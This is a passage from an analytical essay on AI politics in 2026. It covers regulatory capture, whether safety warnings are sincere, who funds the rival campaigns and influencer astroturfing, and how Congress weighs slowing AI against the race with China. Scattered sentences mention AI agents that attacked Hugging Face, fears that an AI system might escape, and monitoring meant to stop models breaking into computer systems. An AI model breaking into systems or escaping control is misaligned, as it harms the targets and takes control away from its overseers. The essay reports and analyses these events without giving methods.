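A newer study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers read 100 news articles on AI regulation and recorded 249 instances of what they regard as capture, such as lobbying, misreading the law and hiring officials. They also sorted the arguments people used to justify these practices into 11 types. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. None of the 11 types was the argument that AI might cause a catastrophe.

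That fits poorly with Andreessen's account, in which fear of catastrophe is the main tool of capture. But the study can't rule his account out. Three-quarters of the articles came from Reuters and from a few months around three AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025, well before the warnings of 2026. Birhane and colleagues also had trouble agreeing on what they saw. The two readers of each article at first recorded exactly the same practices in only 21 cases and had none in common in 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The researchers also count breaking existing law as capture, which makes the total larger than a narrower definition would.

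Both studies found evidence of the fourth channel, the movement of staff between government and industry. The articles contained ten prominent cases, six of them in the United States. In four cases, the official still owned part of a company while in office. Wei and colleagues report that large AI developers have hired former congressional staff who had worked on important AI policies. A company can use such people to strengthen, weaken or stop a law, so hiring them is evidence of influence but doesn't show what the company wants.

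A company that publishes safety tests and promises to behave well can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge on how companies use "AI safety" against oversight. Critics who assume every mention of safety is a request for more rules could easily miss this.

### What Coxon's resignation shows

The claim that the fear is fake has the least support. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is evidence that he was sincere, because an insincere person would be unlikely to accept the financial loss. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, and someone who leaves after a short time, as Coxon did, usually gives up most of them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when he left.

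He did get a huge audience in return. An ambitious person might think that was worth a lot of money, though he could hardly have counted on it when he resigned. Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google got far less attention. O'Callahan had been working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and said he enjoyed the job but thought AI was already progressing too fast.

These resignations are strong evidence that Coxon and O'Callahan meant what they said, but weaker evidence of the executives' sincerity, since the executives kept their jobs and shares. They also can't show how common the fear is, because the most worried employees are the most likely to leave. But Coxon was describing what his colleagues believed, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed his account. If Amodei were pretending, he would have to fool the people who work with him every day or rely on all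 of them to keep his secret.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that limits on what staff may say also count against both the marketing claim and the charge of capture. He says that most of the people who talk publicly about their fear of extinction are former employees, and that current employees face pressure from colleagues and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. He reasons that a company that wanted to spread fear would not silence its most frightened employees or leave them feeling that they must resign to speak.

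The argument counts against the claim that a company wants as much fear as possible. It counts less against the claim that a company wants to control the message, because advertisers also decide who speaks and when. Companies also have legal reasons to restrict public statements before a share sale. Mowshowitz does not document the restrictions, and they cannot be very strict, since Hubinger kept his job after publicly backing Coxon, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter from AI company employees.

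Some of the movement's fiercest opponents also think the fear is sincere. The Dossier, a newsletter that accuses safety advocates of wanting to be AI's "permanent gatekeepers", says most of them mean what they say. It objects that they want power over everyone else's AI. Its view of their sincerity is more persuasive than a friend's would be, because an opponent who admits they are sincere gives up an easy argument.

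### Does fear sell?

The Dossier distinguishes these believers from companies such as Anthropic, which it says offer a "commercially useful" version of the fear. On this account, a company makes its product seem powerful by telling the public that AI is dangerous, and makes itself seem trustworthy by adding that a careful developer can manage it.

Anthropic's planned share sale gives it a strong financial motive to say things that raise its value. If the company is worth $2 trillion, a 1% increase from such talk would add $20 billion, as much as the hypothetical safety law would cost it in four thousand years. The share price is therefore a better place to look for a financial motive than the cost of compliance.

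Talk of catastrophe could just as easily lower the price. A limit on training more powerful models would threaten the growth that investors are paying for, and customers may not want to buy an AI system whose maker says it might escape. The fear has already contributed to legal trouble. thezvi reports that a campaign group has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, that California's attorney general has sent it an investigative subpoena, and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents alone would have led to some of this, but executives make investigators' work easier when they say their technology might kill people.

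The listing is evidence of a motive, and the timing of Amodei's essay makes the suspicion reasonable. Evidence that the warnings help sell anything would have to come from customers or investors. One could compare what investors would pay after reading only about a model's abilities with what they would pay after also reading about the danger. The company's prospectus will be of limited use because American law requires a company that sells shares to disclose serious risks, so its lawyers would insist on a warning whether or not its executives believed it.

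Marketing also can't explain why academics with nothing to sell signed the 2023 extinction statement, or why Coxon spoke out when he no longer had an employer to promote.

A company could make its warnings more believable by supporting rules that would cost it a lot. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity, because the law mostly required what the company was already doing. Its opposition to the ten-year ban is somewhat better evidence, because the ban would have spared it future rules that might be much more expensive. Anthropic would be far more convincing if it supported a binding limit on its own next model, with penalties for breaking it.

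## Who pays for the campaigns, and what that shows

The two sides in the fight over AI regulation accuse each other of buying support. David Sacks blames Americans' distrust of AI on billionaires who fund warnings about extinction, while safety advocates say AI investors are paying for the attacks on them. Both sides spend a great deal, but the important questions are whether they hide it and whether the people they pay believe what they are saying.

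### Astroturfing and ordinary campaigning

Astroturfing is presenting a paid or centrally directed campaign as spontaneous public support. Suppose a supermarket chain wants to build a shop and some residents object. If the chain buys advertisements under its own name, it is advocating openly. If it funds three local groups that already wanted the shop, the groups share a funder. If those groups hold their rallies on the same Saturday, they are coordinating, as most campaigns do. The chain is astroturfing if it pays people to tell the council that they are just neighbours who want the shop.

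Three questions apply to any campaign: who paid for it, whether the audience knew, and whether the speakers would hold the view without the money. Nobody can answer the last one for certain, but it helps to know what the speakers said before they were paid and whether they have ever said it when it hurt their own interests.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who want light, uniform national rules for AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) uses Federal Election Commission filings to trace $125 million of the group's funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South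 Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The main donors are therefore easy to identify. They are also paying to promote their own view, so the question is whether their investments influenced that view, not whether the campaign's money did.

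Voters who see the advertisements learn much less. Leading the Future passes most of its money to Think Big, which targets Democrats, and American Mission, which targets Republicans. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the group is copying a strategy that worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024, talking about whatever voters already cared about. The advertisements keep voters from knowing what the sponsor wants, though this isn't quite astroturfing because they don't pretend to come from the public.

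Some of the spending is also hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. The super PAC did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

OpenAI says it has given the group no money or other support. But Obsolete cites a WIRED report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set the group up. Lehane says he is not involved in its daily work and has given it no feedback since it launched. New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer pointed out that when an executive donates in a "personal capacity", the company can either disown the gift or take credit for it.

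The clearest evidence of disguised payment concerns Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit sister group, which doesn't have to name its donors. Marketing agencies working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. They also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she described the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. A Russian-language summary of her article, The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, includes a suggested script in which the influencer says she has just found out that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI and that it might get hold of her children's data. An influencer who needed this script probably didn't already hold that view.

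Build American AI had already paid lifestyle influencers to praise American innovation. One of them, with 1.4 million followers, labelled her April 1 Instagram post as an advertisement but did not at first name the advertiser. The Insider found that the post later included a line saying she was proud to partner with Build American AI.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that it had not known an outside vendor was using the service and had stopped working with that vendor.

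In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston connect Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, and "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn the world about it. Lorenz and Johnston report that "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers, and that both accounts started posting about AI on the same day in October 2025. Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home, "Jonathan Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC later blamed that sort of language for the attack.

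If the group ran both accounts, it invented a violent opponent as well as a supporter, which is worse than ordinary astroturfing. The timing alone would not prove the connection. Johnston also campaigns against the companies he investigates, and The Harvard Salient, a student publication, reports that OpenAI has accused the Midas Project of being a front for Elon Musk.

### Anthropic's gift and the undisclosed donors

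Public First Action, which wants stronger AI safeguards, is the same kind of non-profit as Build American AI. It passes money to three super PACs: one that backs Democrats, one that backs Republicans and one that backs both. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and said publicly that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, according to Birnbaum in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

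Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the company's money to influence federal elections. News organisations had reported that the money would help elect candidates. Those reports made the group look like a stronger rival to Leading the Future than it was, and neither Anthropic nor the group had corrected them. By September 30 the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

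The restriction makes less difference than it seems to. A non-profit of this kind may not make elections its main activity, which people usually take to mean that elections must make up less than half of its spending. Each dollar that Public First Action spends on educating the public therefore lets it spend almost another dollar on elections. Anthropic's $40 million could allow nearly $40 million of election spending, funded by other donors, without breaking the restriction.

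Voters can't find out who most of those other donors are. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that anonymous donors had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million through the non-profit. That figure is now out of date, as Koltai's totals from the election filings add up to $24.3 million (1.0 + 15.4 + 7.9). Anthropic's money can't be used on elections, a condition Sledge (2026) also reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, so the full $24.3 million presumably came from donors the public can't identify.

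Some supporters did give openly. Dario Amodei donated $1 million of his own money directly to a super PAC, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Two of Anthropic's researchers also gave directly. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000, told Transformer that collecting other donations through the non-profit "seems pretty standard". Public First Action would not discuss its donors.

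Cohen is right that the practice is common, but Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future names the donors to its election campaigns and Public First Action mostly doesn't, so the safety side does worse on this point. Its super PACs also copy the industry's advertisements. In Texas they ran one ad appealing to Trump's supporters and another appealing to his critics, and neither mentioned AI.

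### Paid creators on the safety side

Safety groups pay influencers too. ControlAI, a British non-profit, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel that got 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, and 60% of their posts in that time must be about AI's effects on society, such as automation or the risk of catastrophe.

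These creators have to cover a subject, whereas Build American AI's agencies suggested the wording. But creators who need the income may guess what their sponsors would like to hear. The Inquirer doesn't report how each video disclosed its sponsor, so viewers may not always have known.

Green was unusually candid with the newspaper about his own view, apart from the sponsorship: "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", though he takes the opposing views seriously. Viewers would be wrong to take the sponsored episode as a sign that Green himself fears extinction.

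ControlAI paid for an audience. The videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 got a combined total of just over 8,000 views, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. So even if every paid speaker is sincere, the number of warnings people see online is a poor guide to how many people decided to give a warning.

Much of the safety movement's money comes from grants unrelated to influencers. Over the past decade, donors such as Dustin Moskovitz of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Jaan Tallinn spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits, research and advocacy aimed at universities, governments and AI companies. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supports several AI safety groups. If the two men still hold the Anthropic shares they bought early on, they, like Andreessen and Horowitz, have a financial interest in the debate.

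Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology, estimated that Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried had together put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor (cited in Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

### The sums compared

| Money | Amount | Date reported | Source |
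|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future: received from its main donors | $125 million | November 2, 2026 | Koltai, from election filings |
| Public First Action: raised | $80 million, half from Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | Scripps News |
| Public First Action: passed to its super PACs | $24.3 million | November 2, 2026 | Koltai, from election filings |
| Meta: planned for state elections | $65 million | February 13, 2026 | Los Angeles Times |
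| All AI super PACs: spent on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | November 5, 2026 | Stan, from a tracking site |
| Four donors: given for work on existential risk | over $1 billion | November 10, 2025 | Roytburg, from Weiss-Blatt |
| Build American AI: raised | not disclosed | – | – |

The $1 billion is much larger than the other sums, but donors gave it over many years, and it paid for technical research as well as advocacy. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be about $100 million a year. Leading the Future raised money at the same rate in its first fifteen months, nearly all of it for politics. The table leaves out ordinary lobbying by AI companies.

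The election figures are approximate. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, which should have left $73 million of its $125 million. Yet The Intercept found only $34 million in cash across the network in October. The reports may cover different dates, or some donors may have promised money they had not yet paid.

The industry is sometimes outspent. In the most expensive contest, a New York primary in June, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First's network spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending lower, at $21.3 million, but Bores's supporters still spent more.

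### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. His argument holds only if a few donors gave the money, the money paid for a publicity campaign, and the campaign made Americans distrust AI.

There is good evidence for the first. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their funding to the same few people. She argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that journalists who report a warning about AI should also report who funds the person giving it. That is sensible advice, and it also applies to Sacks, who has launched his own AI super PAC.

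The second claim is partly true, because some of the money paid for publicity, but a lot of it paid for research. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map are more fragmented than she and Sacks suggest. Universities, non-profits and blogs may use the same language because they read one another, without anyone directing them.

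The third claim, that the donors' money shaped public opinion, has the least support. Sacks pointed out that 83% of people surveyed in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their press, their politics and their recent economic growth, so the gap doesn't establish what effect the donors' money had. The public's concerns also differ from the donors', which counts against the claim. Adelstein observed that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

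Sacks could answer that warnings about extinction make people distrust AI in general. The Zurich headline experiments offer limited support for this, but they can't show how much of the country's distrust came from grants. Electricity bills and fear of unemployment would have made some people dislike AI anyway.

Opponents have since published much larger totals. A Bull Moose Project report put past spending by a "tight network of donors" at $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted on the link-sharing site bubbles.town. The article describes this as money that doomers have spent. But Coefficient Giving, the donor at the centre of that network, also funds causes other than AI, so its total spending would greatly exaggerate what it has spent on warnings about AI. The article also quotes the head of Build American AI, which conceals its own donors, complaining about the "huge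 ecosystem" behind these warnings.

### The Stanford Review's case for a plan

After Amodei's essay, the Stanford Review, a student publication, accused effective altruists of carrying out a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown, using the attack on Hugging Face, the July letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation. It based this accusation on a large number of connections.

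- **The letter.** Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise it. Encode takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. One of Guidelight's leaders was previously a director at a charity that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation.
- **The investigation.** METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the break-in. Coefficient Giving is one of Redwood's largest donors, and all three of the investigators had worked with effective altruist organisations.
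- **The resignation.** The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his warning. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but Encode's general counsel was among the people who reposted the warning within 15 minutes.

The grants and jobs are evidence of shared funding and a close social circle. The 18 minutes show that Coxon prepared his announcement, since the interview must have taken place before the newspaper published it. People who resign in protest often speak to a reporter first. If somebody helped him with publicity, it would be useful to know who, but that would not show that his resignation was part of a plan that also included the letter and Amodei's essay.

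In such a small field, one would also expect these connections without any plan. Suppose nine in ten of the people qualified to investigate runaway AI agents have worked for one of these groups. The chance that three of them chosen at random would all have such a connection is 0.9³, or about 73%. The nine in ten is invented, but whatever the real figure is, the Review would need to show that the connections are more common among these investigators than in the field as a whole.

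Some of its evidence suggests that these people formed their opinions first and found funders who agreed with them later. It notes that Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has had an account on the effective altruism forum since 2014 and founded a student group in 2015, seven years before METR existed. Redwood's founder has also been on the forum since 2014. The funding may well have made their views more influential, but that is different from paying them to express views they don't hold.

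The Review also notes that Anthropic is the largest donor to Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who introduced an amended AI bill on July 23. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future also supported Obernolte and praised his leadership on AI. His support from both sides shows that a donation doesn't prove a politician is part of the donor's plan.

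The article includes no replies from the people it accuses. Coxon had written in his original post that it was "not a marketing stunt". Obsolete argued in his defence that no astroturf campaign could have reached so many people in a day. This argument is weak because a paid campaign can start something that the public then spreads for free. Coxon's financial sacrifice is better evidence in his favour. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but thinks that industry insiders are promoting much of the outrage about these groups.

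The Harvard Salient makes a similar accusation about universities, saying that effective altruist organisations pay graduates to organise on campuses while "pretending to be fellow undergraduates". This would be astroturfing if true, but the jobs are advertised openly. Sarah Bluhm, who helps lead NEST, a group that advises student clubs, told the magazine that students choose their own leaders and positions, and that no NEST role involves attending classes. Her co-president, Matt Reardon, said that staff sometimes arrange speakers and social events, and that he wouldn't object to their attending classes where they were welcome. His answer confirms that there is more paid help than a new student might suppose, but not that anyone poses as an undergraduate.

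Better evidence of a coordinated paid campaign would connect particular payments to particular messages. Model Republic, the Midas Project's news site, came close to this on November 16, 2026, with *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* The article identified more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to share articles, most of which supported the AI industry or the Trump administration's policies on it. Their links passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers by the click or action, and the address included a code for each influencer and campaign. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one did and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

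The Stanford Review has no comparable evidence that anyone paid for the letter, the investigation or the resignation. But for most of the campaigns, the tracking codes lead only to the marketing firm, not to the client who hired it. Some of the articles attacked OpenAI as "woke", and Brockman is unlikely to have wanted to pay for those.

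## How policymakers receive the message

A member of Congress may believe the warnings about AI, agree that it should slow down, and still do nothing. Unlike someone answering a poll, she has to consider whether a bill can pass, what it would do to the economy and the rivalry with China, who would pay for advertisements against her, and which party would get the credit.

### What officials weigh

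Whether Congress can regulate AI depends partly on how many seats each party holds. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants strong regulation, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding President Trump's veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but not enough to survive a veto, so he recommends smaller steps, such as protecting whistleblowers, questioning companies under oath and adding money for AI oversight to bills that a president can hardly refuse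 to sign.

A bill can also fail because of who would benefit from passing it. In 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte presented the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. It would have applied the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI nationwide and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

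Prominent safety groups also rejected the draft, because it overrode state laws. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that one group ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He liked the draft but concedes that it was probably never going to pass. He worries more that the next legislator who cares about safety but disagrees with the safety groups on something else may now keep quiet. He says industry spending has also led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI altogether. A politician's silence is therefore poor evidence that she thinks the danger is imaginary.

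Economic growth gives officials another reason to hesitate, because voters would blame them for a recession but wouldn't credit them for preventing a catastrophe. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) reports Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the United States cannot let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that David Sacks warned in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. A year later, technology shares fell after the Democrats' victory because investors feared that companies would build data centres more slowly.

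### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

Governments have changed the words they use for AI several times since 2023, and the policy has not always changed with them.

**Safety.** In November 2023 Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not commit them to any particular law. But a change in policy did accompany the safety framing, as Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around that time, with staff who could test new models.

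At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. US policy had already changed three weeks earlier, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Neither the American nor the British government signed the summit's closing statement.

**Security.** A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Little changed for people worried about catastrophe, because the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities. AI ethics critics lost more, since bias is one of their main concerns.

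**Standards and innovation.** In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a break with officials who he said had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and still examined risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also began assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burdened American companies. The change did not remove any regulatory power, because the institute had never been able to compel companies to do anything.

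The administration dislikes the word "safety", but in June 2026 it was still preparing for attacks by advanced AI. An executive order published that month gave officials 30 days to improve the defences of national security computer systems, and said the government's cybersecurity work would strengthen "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026).

**Super intelligence.** On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It is one page long and voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of oversight:

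1. controls inside the company, including monitoring to ensure that models don't break into computer systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

These would be useful precautions against another attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, and companies can ignore it without breaking any law. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

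On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" wherever the law allows, and asked for an official definition within 60 days, by November 28. He had earlier asked his followers to vote on "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence, Mother Jones reports. Safety researchers reserve "superintelligence" for future machines, but the order applies the term to the AI that agencies already use. Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the campaigners' slogan after the next serious incident, and an official who follows the order could take that as a demand to ban all AI.

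The administration has since done some of the work expected of a safety institute. In October its new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It also put Emil Michael in charge of setting up a way to report incidents. According to Mother Jones, Michael had earlier told Fox News that promoters of "extinction, death-cult-like philosophies" were part of a coordinated campaign to scare people.

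### The race with China

The most common argument against slowing down accepts that AI is powerful and says that this is exactly why America must build it first. It has three premises:

1. A slowdown would be unilateral, because China would carry on.
2. The lead is decisive, so whoever builds the most powerful AI first gains a lasting advantage.
3. A Chinese developer would be less careful than an American one.

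The first premise is a prediction about China's government, and it's no longer safe to assume that China would refuse to discuss limits. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #73*. In September the two countries announced a dialogue on AI. Talks are not a promise to slow down, and neither country would trust such a promise without a way to check that the other was keeping it. But many people who want a slowdown are asking for a joint one, so the premise doesn't apply to what they propose.

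An American slowdown might also slow China, even without an agreement. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may well be able to steal American companies' models. If so, China also gains from each American advance, and racing ahead won't preserve the American lead for long. Better protection against theft would help preserve it more than speed would.

There is some new evidence for the second premise. In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast at Anthropic as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was likely due to AI helping with research. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. If AI speeds up AI research, a country a few months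 ahead may get further ahead. But the same process makes it harder for people to supervise what they are building, so someone who cites it to argue for racing can't dismiss the fear of losing control as fantasy. A lead is of little use to a country that can't control its AI, which bears on Smith's question about what would happen after America won.

Senators disagree about the third premise. At a hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026, one said that China "isn't concerned with human life". Another argued that a tightly controlled communist society would never let AI get out of control, so China would have to stop when it met the same problems, according to an account that thezvi reprints. Both reasoned from the character of the Chinese state, not from the safety records of its companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, which makes it harder to assume that American developers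 are careful, though it doesn't show that Chinese developers are more careful.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if losing some of the lead would be more dangerous than building AI in a hurry. Some invented numbers show why.

| | America races | America slows down alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that America gets there first | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if America is first | 10% | 4% |
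| Chance of catastrophe if China is first | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 11% | 10.4% |

The overall risk from racing is 11% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%). Slowing down is slightly safer, even though China carries on in both columns and is always less careful. If the slowdown cut America's chance of being first to 50%, the overall risk from slowing down would be 12%, and racing would be safer. The table covers only accidents. A government that also fears what China would do with a powerful AI it *could* control has another reason to race, and a debate about accidents won't change its mind.

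### Congress after the warnings

Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington to see one representative after Jacob Coxon's resignation, at least six came through the room "frantically asking a bunch of questions", he told the magazine Intelligencer (quoted by thezvi). They wanted to know how much time was left and what to do. These are basic questions, and some of the people asking them will have to vote on AI bills within months.

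The Senate hearing suggests that some members were already well informed. A subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee questioned the heads of METR and Apollo Research, among others, and Josh Hawley, a very conservative Missouri Republican, brought a slide about the Hugging Face attack. The senators apparently all wanted new legislation and much stricter liability for AI developers. One asked whether Congress should make recursive self-improvement illegal. They talked about future models causing loss of life, but not necessarily extinction. This account comes from a commentator who was delighted by the hearing, and senators who choose to attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more worried than the rest.

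Belief in the danger of AI doesn't determine what a legislator proposes. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the progressives in the House, became convinced of the risk of extinction after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to thezvi. But the bill he and Sara Jacobs proposed in August was about protecting workers. After the election he promised to defend "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. His list includes lives but starts with jobs, the concern most of his colleagues hear about from voters.

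Democrats agree that voters are angry about AI but disagree about what to do, and one party insider said "there is no plan." Irwin and colleagues describe progressives around Bernie Sanders who want moratoriums and protection for workers, and business-friendly members who would rather pace AI than ban it. Other Democrats want to start with the disclosure rules that California and New York already have, and some have adopted the safety groups' demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports.

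President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. He also claimed that the people warning about it were "the same people" who had warned about climate change, and promised that the public would soon learn whom they were working for. But according to Wiblin, Republican senators Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have led efforts to act on AI. In Florida, the Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, featured his lawsuit against OpenAI in his campaign advertisements.

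This split predates September 2026. In November 2025 Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because the president's main adviser on AI represented "Big Tech". Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and campaigners for child safety. His complaint was about families and jobs, so a Republican can oppose the White House on AI without agreeing that AI might kill everyone.

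### What the midterms measured

Safety advocates could point to two results from November 3. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that supports regulating AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. Voters had also gone against data centres in 44 of the 45 local ballot measures on them that officials had counted when WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* appeared, with two still uncounted.

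Neither result shows how much voters care about catastrophic risk. Tomorrow Together's candidates supported limits on data centres as well as on AI, in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, so their victories can't be credited to either position. Committees can also choose candidates who are likely to win anyway. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them won, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which reports both sets of figures, notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the group's higher win rate doesn't show that voters preferred the industry's side.

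Six wins out of six is also less impressive than it sounds. The chance that all six would win is about 1.6% (0.5⁶) if each candidate had an even chance, but about 38% if each had the 85% success rate of Leading the Future's candidates.

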